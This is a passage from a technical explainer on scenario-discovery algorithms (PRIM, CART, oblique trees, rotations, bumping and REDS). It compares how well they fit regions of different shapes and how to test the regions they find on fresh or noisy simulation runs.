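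A count of the restricted factors also doesn't show whether their limits share an understandable cause, or whether anyone will be able to observe the factors in time to act. Ter Horst and colleagues call for better measures that don't depend on the algorithm.

Researchers could in principle measure directly how well people understand a box by showing it to them, describing some futures, and asking which ones fall inside it and what the policy would cost there. The share of correct answers would be a better measure of understanding than the number of factors.

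Until somebody does this routinely, Schwartz's rule of thumb of three or four regions with two or three factors each is a reasonable upper limit, although it predates computed boxes. PRIM's last box, with six factors, is too complicated by this rule, and box 21 slightly exceeds the limit. The three-factor box and the three leaves are both within it, but their coverage is 0.76 and 0.94, so the rule still allows large differences in coverage.

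### Experiments with users

Researchers have run a few experiments on how people respond to scenarios of this kind. Apart from the expert interviews described earlier, Parker and colleagues ran two experiments on rotated boxes. Rotation replaces the original factors with weighted combinations of them. A box that limits these combinations can follow a slanted boundary, so it may be more accurate while restricting fewer variables.

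Users preferred the simpler, more accurate results from rotation, but mainly when the combined factors were similar in concept. A weighted sum of gasoline and diesel prices is roughly "the price of fuel", but a weighted sum of biofuel yield and demand elasticity has no obvious meaning. Each combination usually counts as one restriction, so the result is evidence that people care about what restrictions mean as well as how many there are. However, it only concerns preferences, and people can misuse a description they prefer.

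The fishery experiment from the first section did examine participants' choices. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) had participants balance several objectives under large uncertainty, using a tool that displayed either scenarios or forecasts.

Andrew Parker, who worked on both studies, described the design further in a talk covered by Maven's Notebook in *Considering the Role of Individual Cognition When Using Scenarios* (2023). The team randomly assigned participants to the two displays. Of the 79 possible combinations of policies, the team had identified 18 as having a relatively high expected value and had designed 5 of those 18 to be robust as well.

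Both groups explored the options in much the same way and found strategies with high expected value equally often. The scenario group chose robust strategies more often, which Gong and colleagues attribute largely to its focus on the worst futures. People with the forecast display were more likely to agree that they tended to imagine a single future and plan for it. Only the forecast display gave probabilities, but according to Maven's Notebook, this extra information didn't appear to help.

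Random assignment makes this fairly good evidence that the display changed the choices. Whether the choices were better depends on how much one values protection against bad outcomes. The robust strategies here were also among those with high expected value, so choosing them didn't mean accepting a poor average. The experiment doesn't help with choosing between boxes, because everyone with the scenario display saw the same kind of scenarios. A study would have to vary density and the number of factors to test whether a density of 0.77 serves people better than 0.72, or three factors better than four.

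In the talk, Parker also cautioned that people tend to judge a detailed story as more likely than a vague one, even though added detail can never make it more likely. For example, a hot, urbanized future can seem more likely than a hot future. Adding a limit to a box has the same effect. Box 21 lies entirely inside the three-factor box, so it can't be more probable, but its narrative may sound more convincing because it also mentions the cost of producing biofuel. This is another reason to drop limits that contribute little. A second caution was that presenting several scenarios side by side can suggest they are equally likely, even if the analyst never claimed that.

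Parker stressed that researchers found most of these effects in work on other kinds of decisions and have rarely studied them with scenarios. Few people make scenario-based decisions, their time is expensive, and the decisions are too complex to reproduce easily in a laboratory.

### Searching for all three at once

PRIM is designed to increase density, and the analyst considers coverage and interpretability only when reviewing the trajectory. The trajectory is only one path through the possible boxes. If PRIM restricts a third factor early, the analyst never sees the best box that restricts only two. Kwakkel treated the choice as an optimization problem with three objectives: high coverage, high density and few restricted factors. The search should return every box it finds that no other box dominates.

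To make the comparison fair, Kwakkel first improved the way analysts use PRIM. His procedure, which EMA Workbench now includes, runs PRIM once on all the factors and identifies those with significant limits. It then repeats the search on every combination of those factors. For n factors this takes 2^n − 1 searches, so three factors need 7 and nine need 511. The procedure pools the boxes from all the trajectories, discards any box with a limit that fails the quasi-p-value test, and then discards any box that another dominates. It would discard box 21 because its limit on production cost fails the test.

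The alternative was ε-NSGAII, an evolutionary algorithm that starts with a population of random boxes, each restricting only some of the factors. In each round it combines pairs of boxes and makes small changes to their limits, and the boxes that no other box dominates are most likely to stay in the population. The algorithm doesn't peel, so a box can move away from a local optimum instead of only shrinking. Quasi-p-values act as a constraint to keep the algorithm from adding limits that only fit noise.

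Kwakkel tested the evolutionary search and the improved PRIM on the renewable energy data and on data from the European energy model. The evolutionary search did slightly better on all three objectives but needed a lot of computing time. Kwakkel concluded that both methods found essentially the same regions.

The improved PRIM is enough for an analyst with data like these. It modestly extends a search that takes little time, and it fills in the two-factor and three-factor boxes that a single trajectory skips. The number of searches doubles with each additional factor, so it becomes slow if PRIM's first run restricts a dozen factors or more, though such a run is usually a sign of overfitting. The small gain also suggests that looking only one step ahead did little harm on these two ensembles. It could do more harm on others, such as the earlier example with very low and very high growth.

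Kwakkel sees the main benefit of the evolutionary search as letting an analyst add objectives, such as diversity and consistency. Diversity would keep a set of scenarios from repeatedly describing the same problem, and consistency would keep a scenario from combining conditions that are very unlikely to occur together. Neither fits naturally into PRIM's scoring, because both depend on more than the number of cases of interest in a slice.

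## Which algorithm does better, and on which shapes

The evolutionary search gained little over PRIM, but both look only for boxes, and a better search can't help much when no box fits the region containing the cases of interest. Kwakkel left it to future work to describe regions that don't line up with the factors, and other researchers have since tested several ways to do so.

### Regions that boxes fit badly

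Boxes fit badly when a boundary is slanted, because a box limits each factor separately. Suppose a model has two factors, x and y, drawn evenly from 0 to 1, and a plan fails when x + y is above 1.5. The failures fill a triangle in the upper right corner, an eighth of the input space. The table shows how well a box fits this triangle when it has the same lower limit on both factors.

| Lower limit on x and on y | Coverage | Density |
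|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Unequal limits don't help at the bottom of the table, because no box with density 1 can cover more than half of a triangle like this one. The problem gets worse as more factors enter the sum. If n factors trade off in this way, the best box with density 1 has coverage n! ÷ nⁿ, and the smallest box with coverage 1 has density 1 ÷ n!. These values are 0.22 and 0.17 for three factors, and 0.09 and 0.04 for four.

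Several boxes can approximate the slanted edge with a staircase. In the two-factor example, k boxes with a density of 1 can cover at most k ÷ (k + 1) of the triangle, so a coverage of 0.90 takes nine boxes. The single condition "x + y is above 1.5" describes the whole triangle exactly.

A slanted band is even harder. If the plan fails when x and y differ by less than 0.1, the failures form a diagonal strip with a base rate of 0.19. A square box on the diagonal with sides of 0.2 has a density of 0.75 but a coverage of only 0.16. Kwakkel and Cunningham (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery by bagging random boxes*, list ridges among the usual difficulties of hill climbing, and this strip is a ridge. PRIM can only cut parallel to the axes, so narrowing the box also shortens the part of the strip inside it.

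Curved boundaries cause a milder version of the problem. The largest square inside a circle covers 64% of it, and the smallest square around it has a density of 0.79. Rotating the box would solve the problem for a tilted square but doesn't help with a circle.

When there are separate patches, as in the earlier example with very low and very high growth, each may fit its own box well even though no single box fits them all.

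### Recognising a bad fit

An analyst with twenty factors can't see the shape of the region directly, but a slanted boundary produces recognizable signs in the results. One sign is a staircase of leaves, in which the limit on one factor changes with the value of another. Leaves 5 and 8 in the renewable energy data form a short staircase.

ter Horst (2025), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, gives a clearer example. The cases of interest lie mainly in a tilted four-sided region of a square. Inside it, 95% of the points are cases of interest, and outside it 5% are. With a minimum leaf size of 5%, CART produced 15 leaves and labelled three of them "of interest", for a coverage of 0.63 and a density of 0.89.

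Two other leaves had densities of 0.45 and 0.46, just short of a majority. Each held 9% of all the cases of interest, so including both would raise coverage to about 0.81 and lower density to about 0.73. When a leaf of middling density lies next to a dense one, the boundary often runs through it. When ter Horst reduced the minimum leaf size to 1%, coverage rose to 0.80 and density to 0.92, but the tree needed more and narrower boxes.

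PRIM's trajectory can also indicate a poor fit. In the reservoir example, density rose from 0.20 to 1 without any loss of coverage because the region was a box. With the triangle, density can rise from 0.50 to 1 only if coverage falls by half. If coverage falls sharply almost as soon as density starts to rise, a box is probably the wrong shape, or the outcome depends on something other than the factors in the search.

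To help tell these apart, the analyst can plot the runs inside the box against two of its restricted factors and mark the cases of interest. A slanted boundary leaves one corner of the box without cases of interest, a round region leaves all four corners without them, and separate patches have a gap between them. If harmless runs are mixed evenly among the cases of interest, changing the shape won't help, and the cause is more likely to be randomness in the model or a factor that the plot doesn't show. A box with four restricted factors has only six such plots, so it is worth looking at all of them.

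### The comparisons of 2008 and 2013

Lempert, Bryant and Bankes tested PRIM and CART in 2008 on known shapes, so that they could compare each result with the true region. According to ter Horst and colleagues, the test used four shapes made of tapered, intersecting barrels, in 3 and in 10 dimensions. Neither algorithm was better overall. In ter Horst's summary, CART did about as well as PRIM on simple problems with few dimensions, but worse than PRIM when there were more dimensions. CART also tended to produce many small boxes, which the analyst then had to merge into scenarios.

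Barrels have curved sides, so neither algorithm could have matched them exactly. *Improving scenario discovery using orthogonal rotations* (Dalal, Han and colleagues, 2013) introduced *PCA-PRIM*, which rotates the inputs before PRIM searches them. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most.

The algorithm works in three steps:

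1. It takes only the cases of interest and calculates how their factor values vary together.
2. It replaces the original factors with new ones that point along the main directions of that variation. Each new factor is a weighted sum of the old ones.
3. It runs ordinary PRIM on the new factors.

In the triangle example, x and y have equal variances among the cases of interest. Their covariance is half as large in magnitude, and it is negative because a case with a low x must have a high y to be of interest. The main directions are therefore x − y and x + y. With these directions as inputs, PRIM can set a single limit on x + y, and the box has a coverage and density of 1.

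The rotation doesn't always match the boundary this well, because it depends only on how the cases are spread out. If the plan fails when x + 2y is above 2.5 and both factors are on the same scale, the nearest direction that PCA finds is about x + 3.3y, so the edge of the rotated box is about 10 degrees off. The same rotation also applies to the whole input space, so it can't fit every part of a boundary that slants in different directions in different regions.

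Dalal and colleagues compared PCA-PRIM with PRIM on ten synthetic datasets, eight with 5 dimensions and two with 15. PCA-PRIM improved on PRIM by 37% on average. According to ter Horst, this is the improvement in F-score, so a score of 0.60 would rise to about 0.82. In a case study of renewable energy policy, the improvement was about 16%.

The larger figure is a poor guide to what an analyst should expect, because the team deliberately chose synthetic regions that were not aligned with the axes. The 16% is more useful because it comes from a model RAND had built for another purpose, although that is only one model.

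Rotation makes the result harder to explain, because each limit in an unrestricted rotation can apply to a weighted sum of every numerical factor in the model. Dalal and colleagues therefore also tested a constrained version that only combines factors within groups chosen by the user, such as a group of fuel prices. It improved on PRIM by only 14% on the synthetic data, but by about 16% in the renewable energy case, the same as the unrestricted version. Grouping related factors also fits Parker and colleagues' finding that users preferred rotated boxes mainly when the combined factors were similar in concept.

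Few analysts have adopted either version. Ter Horst found a handful of applied studies that used the unrestricted rotation and one that used the constrained rotation, a 2013 study of the copper market. According to that study, rotation made the scenarios more accurate but harder to communicate to people without technical training. Rotation also can't handle categorical inputs, such as a choice among six growth scenarios, because the categories have no natural order or distance, so the analyst has to leave these inputs out of the rotation.

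### The 2026 comparison

*Oblique trees* avoid the limits of a single rotation by choosing a new direction at every split. An ordinary tree splits on one factor, while an oblique tree splits on a weighted sum:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≤ v

Here the w's are weights and v is the threshold. Finding the best weights is much harder than finding the best threshold on one factor, because there are infinitely many combinations to try.

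Ter Horst and colleagues tested an oblique tree called HHCART(D). For each class of runs in a node, it finds the direction in which the runs vary most. It reflects the data so that this direction lies along an axis, finds the best ordinary split in the reflected data, and converts that split back into a slanted one. It then compares the result with the best split on a single factor and keeps whichever reduces impurity more. The algorithm is greedy, like CART, and considers only a few directions at each node.

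The comparison used two flat shapes, a tilted rectangle and a barbell (two circles joined by a bar). Each dataset had 10,000 points from a Latin hypercube sample. To imitate a real model, the team blurred the boundaries by relabelling some points outside the shape as cases of interest, with a probability that fell quickly with distance from the edge. The table adds the F-score, calculated from the published coverage and density.

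| Shape | Algorithm | Regions | Coverage | Density | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | PRIM | 1 | 79% | 80% | 0.79 |
| Rectangle | CART | 3 | 70% | 86% | 0.77 |
| Rectangle | HHCART(D) | 2 | 80% | 84% | 0.82 |
| Barbell | PRIM | 2 | 68% | 93% | 0.79 |
| Barbell | CART | 4 | 77% | 90% | 0.83 |
| Barbell | HHCART(D) | 1 | 88% | 79% | 0.83 |

On the barbell, PRIM put one box around each circle and left out the bar, because no further box met the minimum mass and density. CART used four boxes to cover the circles and part of the bar. HHCART(D) enclosed the whole barbell in one region with four slanted boundaries, which also included points beside the bar. A deeper HHCART(D) tree reached 83% on both measures, but it needed three regions and seven slanted boundaries.

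The oblique tree's result on the rectangle is disappointing, since four slanted lines would describe a tilted rectangle exactly. In the thesis's version without blurring, the first split ran close to one side of the rectangle, but later splits did not follow the other sides. By a depth of 8, the tree had divided the rectangle into 16 regions. With blurring there were 49, because the tree kept splitting to separate stray points near the edge. The two regions in the table come from a tree that ter Horst had restricted to prevent this extra splitting.

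### Is PRIM still the algorithm of choice?

Ter Horst and colleagues conclude that it is, and cite a 2024 study by Arzamasov and Böhm that also suggests this. Their results support the conclusion as a judgement about simplicity, but do not show that PRIM is more accurate.

PRIM has a slightly higher F-score than CART on the rectangle, and CART leads by a wider margin on the barbell. The harm formula from the previous section gives the same ranking if a missed case is at least as bad as a false alarm. PRIM's box does less harm on the rectangle if a miss is more than about 0.9 times as bad as a false alarm, and CART's boxes do less harm on the barbell if a miss is more than about 0.4 times as bad. HHCART(D) has the highest F-score on the rectangle and ties with CART on the barbell.

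The team also picked PRIM's boxes by hand from the trajectory, as analysts normally do, but they could see the true shape, which nobody can with a real model. They tuned the other algorithms too, setting the minimum leaf size for CART (10% for the rectangle and 7% for the barbell) and choosing the depth of the oblique tree. The comparison is therefore between three tuned results, and someone else might have tuned them differently.

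Ter Horst and colleagues criticize CART for giving a single fixed result, while PRIM offers a range of boxes. This is only partly true, since changing the tree's settings or the labelling rule also gives other combinations of coverage and density, though it takes more work than picking a point on PRIM's trajectory.

They judged interpretability by the number of regions and the complexity of the limits, and did not test whether people understood the results. Most readers would probably find one box easier to understand than three. But neighbouring leaves can often share a description, as leaves 5 and 8 did in the renewable energy data, and counting them separately then exaggerates the difference.

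The largest gap in the evidence is that the detailed comparison with PRIM covers only two of the benchmark library's eight shapes. Both are two-dimensional, while three of the eight are three-dimensional. In the thesis, CART and six oblique algorithms were tested on all eight shapes, at four levels of blurring, and CART did worst overall. With trees three splits deep, HHCART(D), one of the oblique algorithms, covered more than 90% of the cases of interest in the two-dimensional shapes, against about 80% for CART. In the three-dimensional shapes, it covered more than 75%, against about 55% for CART. Slanted splits therefore help when the boundaries are slanted and the tree has to stay shallow. PRIM was not part of that test, so the results don't show how it would have ranked.

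The better argument against oblique trees comes from a real model. Ter Horst applied all four methods to the European energy model, which has 46 uncertain factors. To keep the slanted rules readable, he first kept only the two to five most influential factors. HHCART(D) still produced complicated rules, but they were "merely disguised versions of simple, one-factor rules", apparently because the weights on all but one factor were too small to matter. If many policy models behave like this one, boxes are adequate more often than you would expect from the geometry, but one model isn't enough to show that they do.

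PRIM is a reasonable default when the aim is a single short scenario for one kind of outcome. There is a good case for CART in other situations:

- CART divides the whole input space, so it also shows where a plan is safe, as it did in the renewable energy data.
- It needs no manual choice of box. Two analysts with the same runs, settings and labelling rule get the same regions, which matters when one side in a dispute might suspect the other of choosing a convenient scenario.
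- It handles several classes in one tree without overlaps, although separate PRIM searches described more of the groups in Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen's comparison on 286 runs.

The second advantage, repeatability, applies to a single ensemble and may not extend to another. The university lecture *Exploratory Modeling & Scenario Discovery* warns that CART can overfit and that its splits can be unstable. If two candidates for the first split have nearly equal scores, a few different runs can change which one CART selects, and every split below it may then change too.

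An analyst who plans to report a PRIM box can still use a tree to check the shape of the region's boundary. If the tree describes the same region with leaves arranged in steps, the boundary is probably slanted, and one of the remedies below may help.

### Other remedies and their price

Sometimes the analyst can guess why a boundary is slanted and add a variable, such as a ratio, that turns the region into a box. Suppose water demand and water supply each vary between 50 and 150 units, and a plan fails when demand exceeds supply by more than 20%. The boundary is a slanted line on a plot of demand against supply. If the analyst adds a column for demand divided by supply, the failure region becomes a box with one limit, "the ratio is above 1.2". In logarithms, the same condition is ln(demand) − ln(supply) > ln 1.2, so adding the ratio is in effect a rotation chosen by hand.

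A ratio of two inputs is safe to include in the search because the analyst can calculate it before running the model, unlike the derived outputs that an earlier section warned about. The two original inputs are usually best left out of that search, since they are correlated with the ratio and could be selected in its place. The ratio can hide differences in scale, though. Demand of 60 with supply of 50 gives the same ratio as demand of 144 with supply of 120, but the shortfall is 10 units in the first case and 24 in the second.

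The main risk is trying too many ratios. Twenty factors form 190 pairs, and with that many ratios some will fit by chance. The analyst should use only ratios that have a meaning in the model and would make sense to a reader who hadn't seen the results. Ratios are particularly relevant to the takeoff models discussed later, in which speed often depends on one quantity relative to another.

For separate patches, the analyst can relabel the cases in the first box and run PRIM again, following the procedure of Guivarch and colleagues described earlier. Ter Horst and colleagues cite that 2016 work as evidence that repeated searches can break a complicated or disconnected region into simple parts. PRIM found the barbell's two circles this way. The approach fails when the first box already surrounds all the patches.

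Repeating the search helps less when the boundary is slanted. In the triangle example, the best pure box, with a density of 1, covers half the failures and contains 6.25% of all runs. Two smaller triangles remain, and the best pure box in each covers only another 12.5% of the failures. Three boxes therefore cover 75%, and covering 87.5% takes seven. With the usual minimum mass of 5%, PRIM would not find the second pure box, which contains only 1.6% of the runs, and would return a larger, less dense box instead.

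**Logistic regression.** The method that Hadjimichael and colleagues used for the Colorado River calculates the probability p of a case of interest from a formula such as

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x + b₂y

The boundary at any chosen probability is a straight line that can be slanted. For a blurred version of the triangle, the estimates might be b₀ = −30 and b₁ = b₂ = 20. The probability is then 0.5 where x + y = 1.5, 0.1 where x + y = 1.39, and 0.9 where x + y = 1.61. The formula gives both the position and the width of the blurred zone, which neither a box nor a leaf can do.

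In the simple formula, each factor can push the outcome in only one direction. If a plan fails at both very low and very high growth, the two effects cancel, and the coefficient for growth may be close to zero even though growth is decisive. Adding a squared term for growth fixes this, and multiplying two factors together allows for interactions. But the analyst has to think of these terms, and each one makes the formula harder to explain. If the boundary is perfectly sharp, the best fit has infinitely large coefficients, so the software may fail or give a warning unless it limits their size.

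A probability formula is harder to turn into a story than a box is. It suits monitoring systems, where a computer can evaluate it each year, and readers who want to see how one factor trades off against another. Researchers haven't compared it systematically with PRIM, and ter Horst and colleagues describe its relative benefits and drawbacks as unclear.

### Matching the method to the symptoms

It makes sense to start with PRIM and a shallow tree, look at the scatter plots, and try a more complicated method only if the plots show a reason to. A slanted boundary isn't always reason enough. In the triangle example, a plain box reaches a coverage of 0.82 and a density of 0.84, which is good enough for many purposes, and the box is easier to explain than a weighted sum.

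| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Density rises while coverage stays high | The region is close to a box | PRIM |
| Leaves form a staircase, or one corner of the box is empty | Slanted boundary | A meaningful ratio, then constrained rotation or logistic regression |
| All corners of the box are empty | Curved boundary | A plain box if it is good enough, otherwise several leaves or squared terms in a logistic regression |
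| Cases of interest form clusters with a gap between them | Separate patches | CART, or PRIM on each side of the gap |
| Harmless runs are mixed evenly through the box | Randomness or a missing factor | A search for the missing factor before any change of algorithm |
| Readers need several classes or the safe regions too | A single box answers too narrow a question | CART, with separate PRIM searches as a check |

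## Testing a region when runs are few or noisy

A region of any shape usually scores better on the runs used to find it than on new runs from the same model. The search compares many candidates and keeps those with the highest density, but it can't distinguish regions where the outcome is common from regions where a few cases of interest happened to fall close together.

Suppose the inputs have no effect, and every run has a 20% chance of being a case of interest. An analyst compares 20 separate boxes of 20 runs each and keeps the densest. There is a 48% chance that this box has a density of 0.40 or more, twice the base rate. On new runs, its density would be about 0.20.

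| Boxes compared | Runs in each | Chance that the best has a density of at least 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | below 0.1% |
| 20 | 20 | 48% |
| 20 | 10 | 92% |
| 100 | 20 | 96% |

More factors give the search more boxes to compare, and a smaller minimum mass allows smaller boxes, so both make false patterns more likely. Rare outcomes do too. At a base rate of 0.05, a box of 20 runs with just 2 cases of interest has double the base rate, and about a quarter of boxes that size would have at least 2 by chance.

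On the renewable energy data, PRIM's last box had a density of 1.00 on the 882 runs that produced it. *REDS* repeatedly ran a similar search on four fifths of the same data and scored the last box on the remaining fifth, where its density averaged 0.84. The settings differed somewhat, so not all of the gap is due to overfitting.

The inflation differs between candidates, so it can change which one scores highest. *REDS* also compared two versions of another box-finding algorithm on 50 samples of 400 runs from a test function with 20 factors. One version could restrict any number of factors, and the other used cross-validation to limit the number. The unlimited version scored higher on the runs it had searched but lower on 20,000 new ones.

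### Scoring the box on fresh runs

The remedy is to keep the limits of the box fixed, run the simulation on new combinations of inputs, and calculate the scores from those runs alone. People who work with medical records or survey data often can't get a second sample, but a simulation can produce one with more computing time.

If only the density is in doubt, the analyst can draw all the new combinations from inside the box. For a box that fills 10% of the input space, 40 such runs are as informative about density as 400 runs spread over the whole space. The analyst can then calculate coverage with the formula from the first section, coverage = density × mass ÷ base rate. The base rate can come from the original ensemble, because the search for the box didn't affect that rate.

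Suppose 30 of 40 fresh runs in the box are cases of interest. The density is 0.75, but another 40 runs would probably give a slightly different number. A standard 95% interval for a share p of n runs (the Wilson interval) is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For p = 0.75 and n = 40, the interval is 0.60 to 0.86. This is good evidence that the box's density is above a base rate of 0.20, but it can't distinguish a density of 0.72 from one of 0.77. With 120 cases in 160 runs, the interval is 0.68 to 0.81, so halving its width takes about four times as many runs.

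The interval is valid only if the analyst chose the box before seeing the fresh runs. An analyst who scores ten boxes on those runs and reports the best has used them to choose the box, and needs another fresh sample to score it.

When simulations are too slow to repeat, analysts usually use cross-validation instead, holding back each part of the runs from the search in turn. Dazard and colleagues stress that every step has to happen inside this loop. For example, if an analyst uses all the runs to pick the five most influential of 46 factors and then cross-validates only the PRIM search, the scores will still be too high because the held-out runs helped to choose the factors. Dazard and colleagues also warn that cross-validated estimates vary widely when there are few observations, and recommend repeating the whole procedure with different random splits. Even then, the result describes how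 well the search procedure tends to do, and the reported box may do better or worse.

### Models with random elements

In many models the same inputs can give different outcomes, because the weather, the order of events or the behavior of individuals is partly random. Each combination of inputs then has a failure probability instead of a fixed label, and a box's density estimates the average failure probability inside it. A box can therefore have the right limits on every factor and still have a density well below 1.

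The analyst can run each combination of inputs once and label that run, or run it several times and label the combination, usually by the average outcome or the share of repeats that fail. The average can hide rare failures. For example, a plan that costs $100 million in nine repeats and $300 million in the tenth has an average cost of $120 million, which is within a $150 million limit even though one repeat in ten exceeds it.

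Labels based on the failure rate avoid this, but they change what density means. Suppose every combination in a box has a 60% chance of failure, and the rule marks a combination if at least half of its repeats fail.

| Repeats per combination | Expected density of the box |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.98 |

The model is the same in all three rows. A density of 0.98 here means that nearly all the combinations fail at least half the time, and the share of runs that fail is much lower than 98%. Any report should therefore give the number of repeats and the rule for counting a combination as a failure.

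Repeats also use up runs that could have gone to new combinations. If a box contains n runs in total, with r repeats of each combination, the variance of the estimated average failure rate is

(r × V + W) ÷ n

where V is the variance of the failure probability between combinations and W is the average randomness within them. Only the first term depends on r, and it grows with r. Suppose half the combinations in the box fail 90% of the time and the other half 30%, so that V is 0.09 and W is 0.15. With 100 runs, the typical error is 0.05 if each run uses a new combination, and 0.10 if there are ten combinations with ten repeats each.

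Single runs are therefore better for most searches. Repeats are worth the extra runs when the question is about each combination, such as where the plan fails more than one time in ten. They are also useful after the search, to find out why a box has a density of only 0.60. If ten repeats at each of a few points inside the box give mixed outcomes at every point, the model's randomness is responsible. If some points always fail and others never do, the box has the wrong limits or leaves out a factor.

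If every run in the ensemble used the same random seed, the fresh runs need different seeds, because the box may describe one particular sequence of random events. In cross-validation, all repeats of an input combination have to stay in the same fold. Otherwise, the box is tested on combinations that the search has already used.

### Combining boxes from random subsets

Kwakkel and Cunningham tried to make PRIM less dependent on luck by borrowing from random forests, a method that grows many trees on random parts of the data and lets them vote. Their version of PRIM works as follows:

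1. Draw a random sample of the runs with replacement, as large as the ensemble. About 37% of the runs don't appear in it.
2. Choose a random subset of the factors.
3. Run PRIM on those runs and factors, and keep all the boxes in the trajectory.
4. Repeat this many times and pool the boxes.
5. Discard every box that another beats on coverage and density.

A few chance results can mislead one search, but most of the other searches will be missing some of those runs. Leaving out factors also makes PRIM try more than one sequence of boxes.

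Kwakkel and Cunningham tested this on three cases that earlier studies had analysed with ordinary PRIM. The new version performed better on new data, handled factors of mixed types better and was less prone to overfitting. They called it bagging, but Arzamasov objects that bagging averages the results of many models, and this procedure doesn't average anything. It selects the best boxes from a pool, which statisticians call *bumping*. Since the average of two boxes generally isn't a box, selecting them means the analyst still gets ordinary boxes to read.

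Picking winners is also the method's weakness, because step 5 can favor boxes that scored well by chance if it uses the same runs as the searches. In a larger comparison on 33 test problems, *REDS* found that the method improved coverage and density only slightly over PRIM. That comparison picked the winners on the original runs, which may have reduced the gain.

The clearer benefit is leaving out irrelevant factors. In an earlier version of the comparison, Arzamasov let each search use only about the square root of the number of factors. On problems with some irrelevant factors, the number of factors the boxes restricted exceeded the number that affected the outcome by about 0.4, compared with 2.8 for ordinary PRIM. Part of this improvement is automatic, because a search given only 4 factors can restrict at most 4. In a power grid model where more than 4 factors mattered, the same limit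 made the boxes worse.

### Using a statistical model to label more points

REDS, the method that Arzamasov and Böhm propose in the paper of the same name, stands for Rule Extraction for Discovering Scenarios. It puts a statistical model between the simulation and PRIM:

1. Run the simulation a few hundred times and label the runs.
2. Train a statistical model, such as a random forest, to predict the label from the inputs.
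3. Draw many new combinations of inputs, typically 100,000, from the same ranges.
4. Label them with the statistical model, which takes seconds.
5. Run PRIM on the new points only.

The new labels help because a random forest uses more of the original runs than PRIM does when it evaluates a slice, even though the labels add no information that wasn't in those runs. PRIM evaluates a slice by counting the cases of interest among only the few runs inside it. A random forest also learns from runs outside the slice that have similar values on the factors that matter.

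Arzamasov compared density estimates from simulation runs with estimates from points labelled by a random forest. The test problem had five factors, and a run was a case of interest if the first factor was above 0.6 and the second above 0.8. With 400 runs, a 5% slice on an irrelevant factor contains 20 runs, and its true density is about 0.08. An estimate from those 20 runs is typically off by 0.06, which is almost as large as the density. With 100,000 points labelled by the random forest, the typical error was 0.014.

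In general, REDS should choose better slices than PRIM when

average of (true density − density under the statistical model)² < d(1 − d) ÷ n

Here d is the true density of the slice and n is the number of simulation runs in it. The right-hand side is the sampling error of plain PRIM. This error is largest late in the search, when the slices contain only one or two runs.

The extra points also allow smaller boxes. In a sample of only 100 runs of the same problem, nine fell in the true region, but PRIM could not shrink its box below 20 runs, so the box contained at least 11 harmless ones. It also restricted two factors that have no effect. With 1,000 points labelled by a random forest, PRIM found a much better box.

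### Measuring whether the answer repeats

Arzamasov and Böhm judged the methods partly by *consistency*, which measures how much the box changes when the same model supplies a different set of runs. For two boxes from separate ensembles of the same size,

consistency = volume of the overlap ÷ volume of the two boxes together

averaged over many pairs. Unlike the resampling check described earlier, this measure depends on where the limits are. For upper limits of 600 and 900 million tons on cheap biomass, whose range starts at 450 million, the consistency is 150 ÷ 450 = 0.33.

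High consistency isn't enough on its own because, as Arzamasov points out, an algorithm that always returned the whole input space would be perfectly consistent but useless. Larger boxes also tend to score higher, so the measure is fairest when comparing boxes of similar size.

### How many runs REDS saves

The final version of *REDS*, from 2021, tested the method on 32 mathematical functions and a simulation of an electricity grid, with between 3 and 30 factors and base rates from 8% to 67%. For each, it used 50 ensembles of 200, 400 and 800 runs, and scored the boxes on 20,000 fresh points. The table gives the averages for 400 runs. "Tuned" means that cross-validation chose the peeling fraction and, for bumping, the number of factors. The REDS column uses boosted trees, which are small trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

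| | PRIM | Tuned PRIM | Tuned bumping | REDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the peeling trajectory | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Density of the last box | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Consistency of the last box | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Factors restricted | 7.8 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Irrelevant factors restricted | 2.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The first row summarises density and coverage along the whole trajectory. REDS did best on the first three measures, and its advantage tended to be larger on problems with more factors. Tuning PRIM also gave a large improvement. Choosing the peeling fraction by cross-validation removed most of the irrelevant limits without any extra model, and is worth doing even without REDS.

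REDS with 400 runs did better than tuned PRIM with 800 on density and on the area under the trajectory. On consistency, REDS with 200 runs did better than every competitor with 800. The paper's claim that REDS saves 50–75% of the runs is based on these results. The first version, from 2019, put the saving at 75%, but its baselines all used a fixed peeling fraction. The team estimates that REDS saves time overall once a single simulation takes more than about two seconds.

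The team also applied REDS with a random forest to two published ensembles without running new simulations. REDS seems to help most where PRIM alone performs poorly. On the renewable energy data, the density of the last box on held-out runs rose from 0.84 to 0.94, consistency rose from 0.41 to 0.61, and the average number of restricted factors fell from 4.9 to 3.8. On a set of 1,000 runs with five factors, density was already 0.97 and hardly changed, though consistency rose from 0.75 to 0.87.

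### When the statistical model spoils the box

Labelling more points with the statistical model reduces random error, but it can't correct the model's mistakes. Suppose a plan fails when demand, on a scale from 0 to 1, is above 0.80, and the model puts the boundary at 0.75. PRIM will find the box "demand above 0.75", with a density of 1.00 on the model's labels. On fresh simulation runs, its density would be 0.20 ÷ 0.25 = 0.80. Using a million points instead of 100,000 would only estimate the wrong limit more precisely. The scores in a report should therefore always come from the simulation.

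A model that averages over neighbouring runs is especially likely to miss small pockets of failure. A pocket that fills 1% of the input space contains about 2 of 200 runs, and the model may predict no failures anywhere in it. PRIM would probably miss the pocket in the original data too, but an analyst looking at that data could at least notice the two failures.

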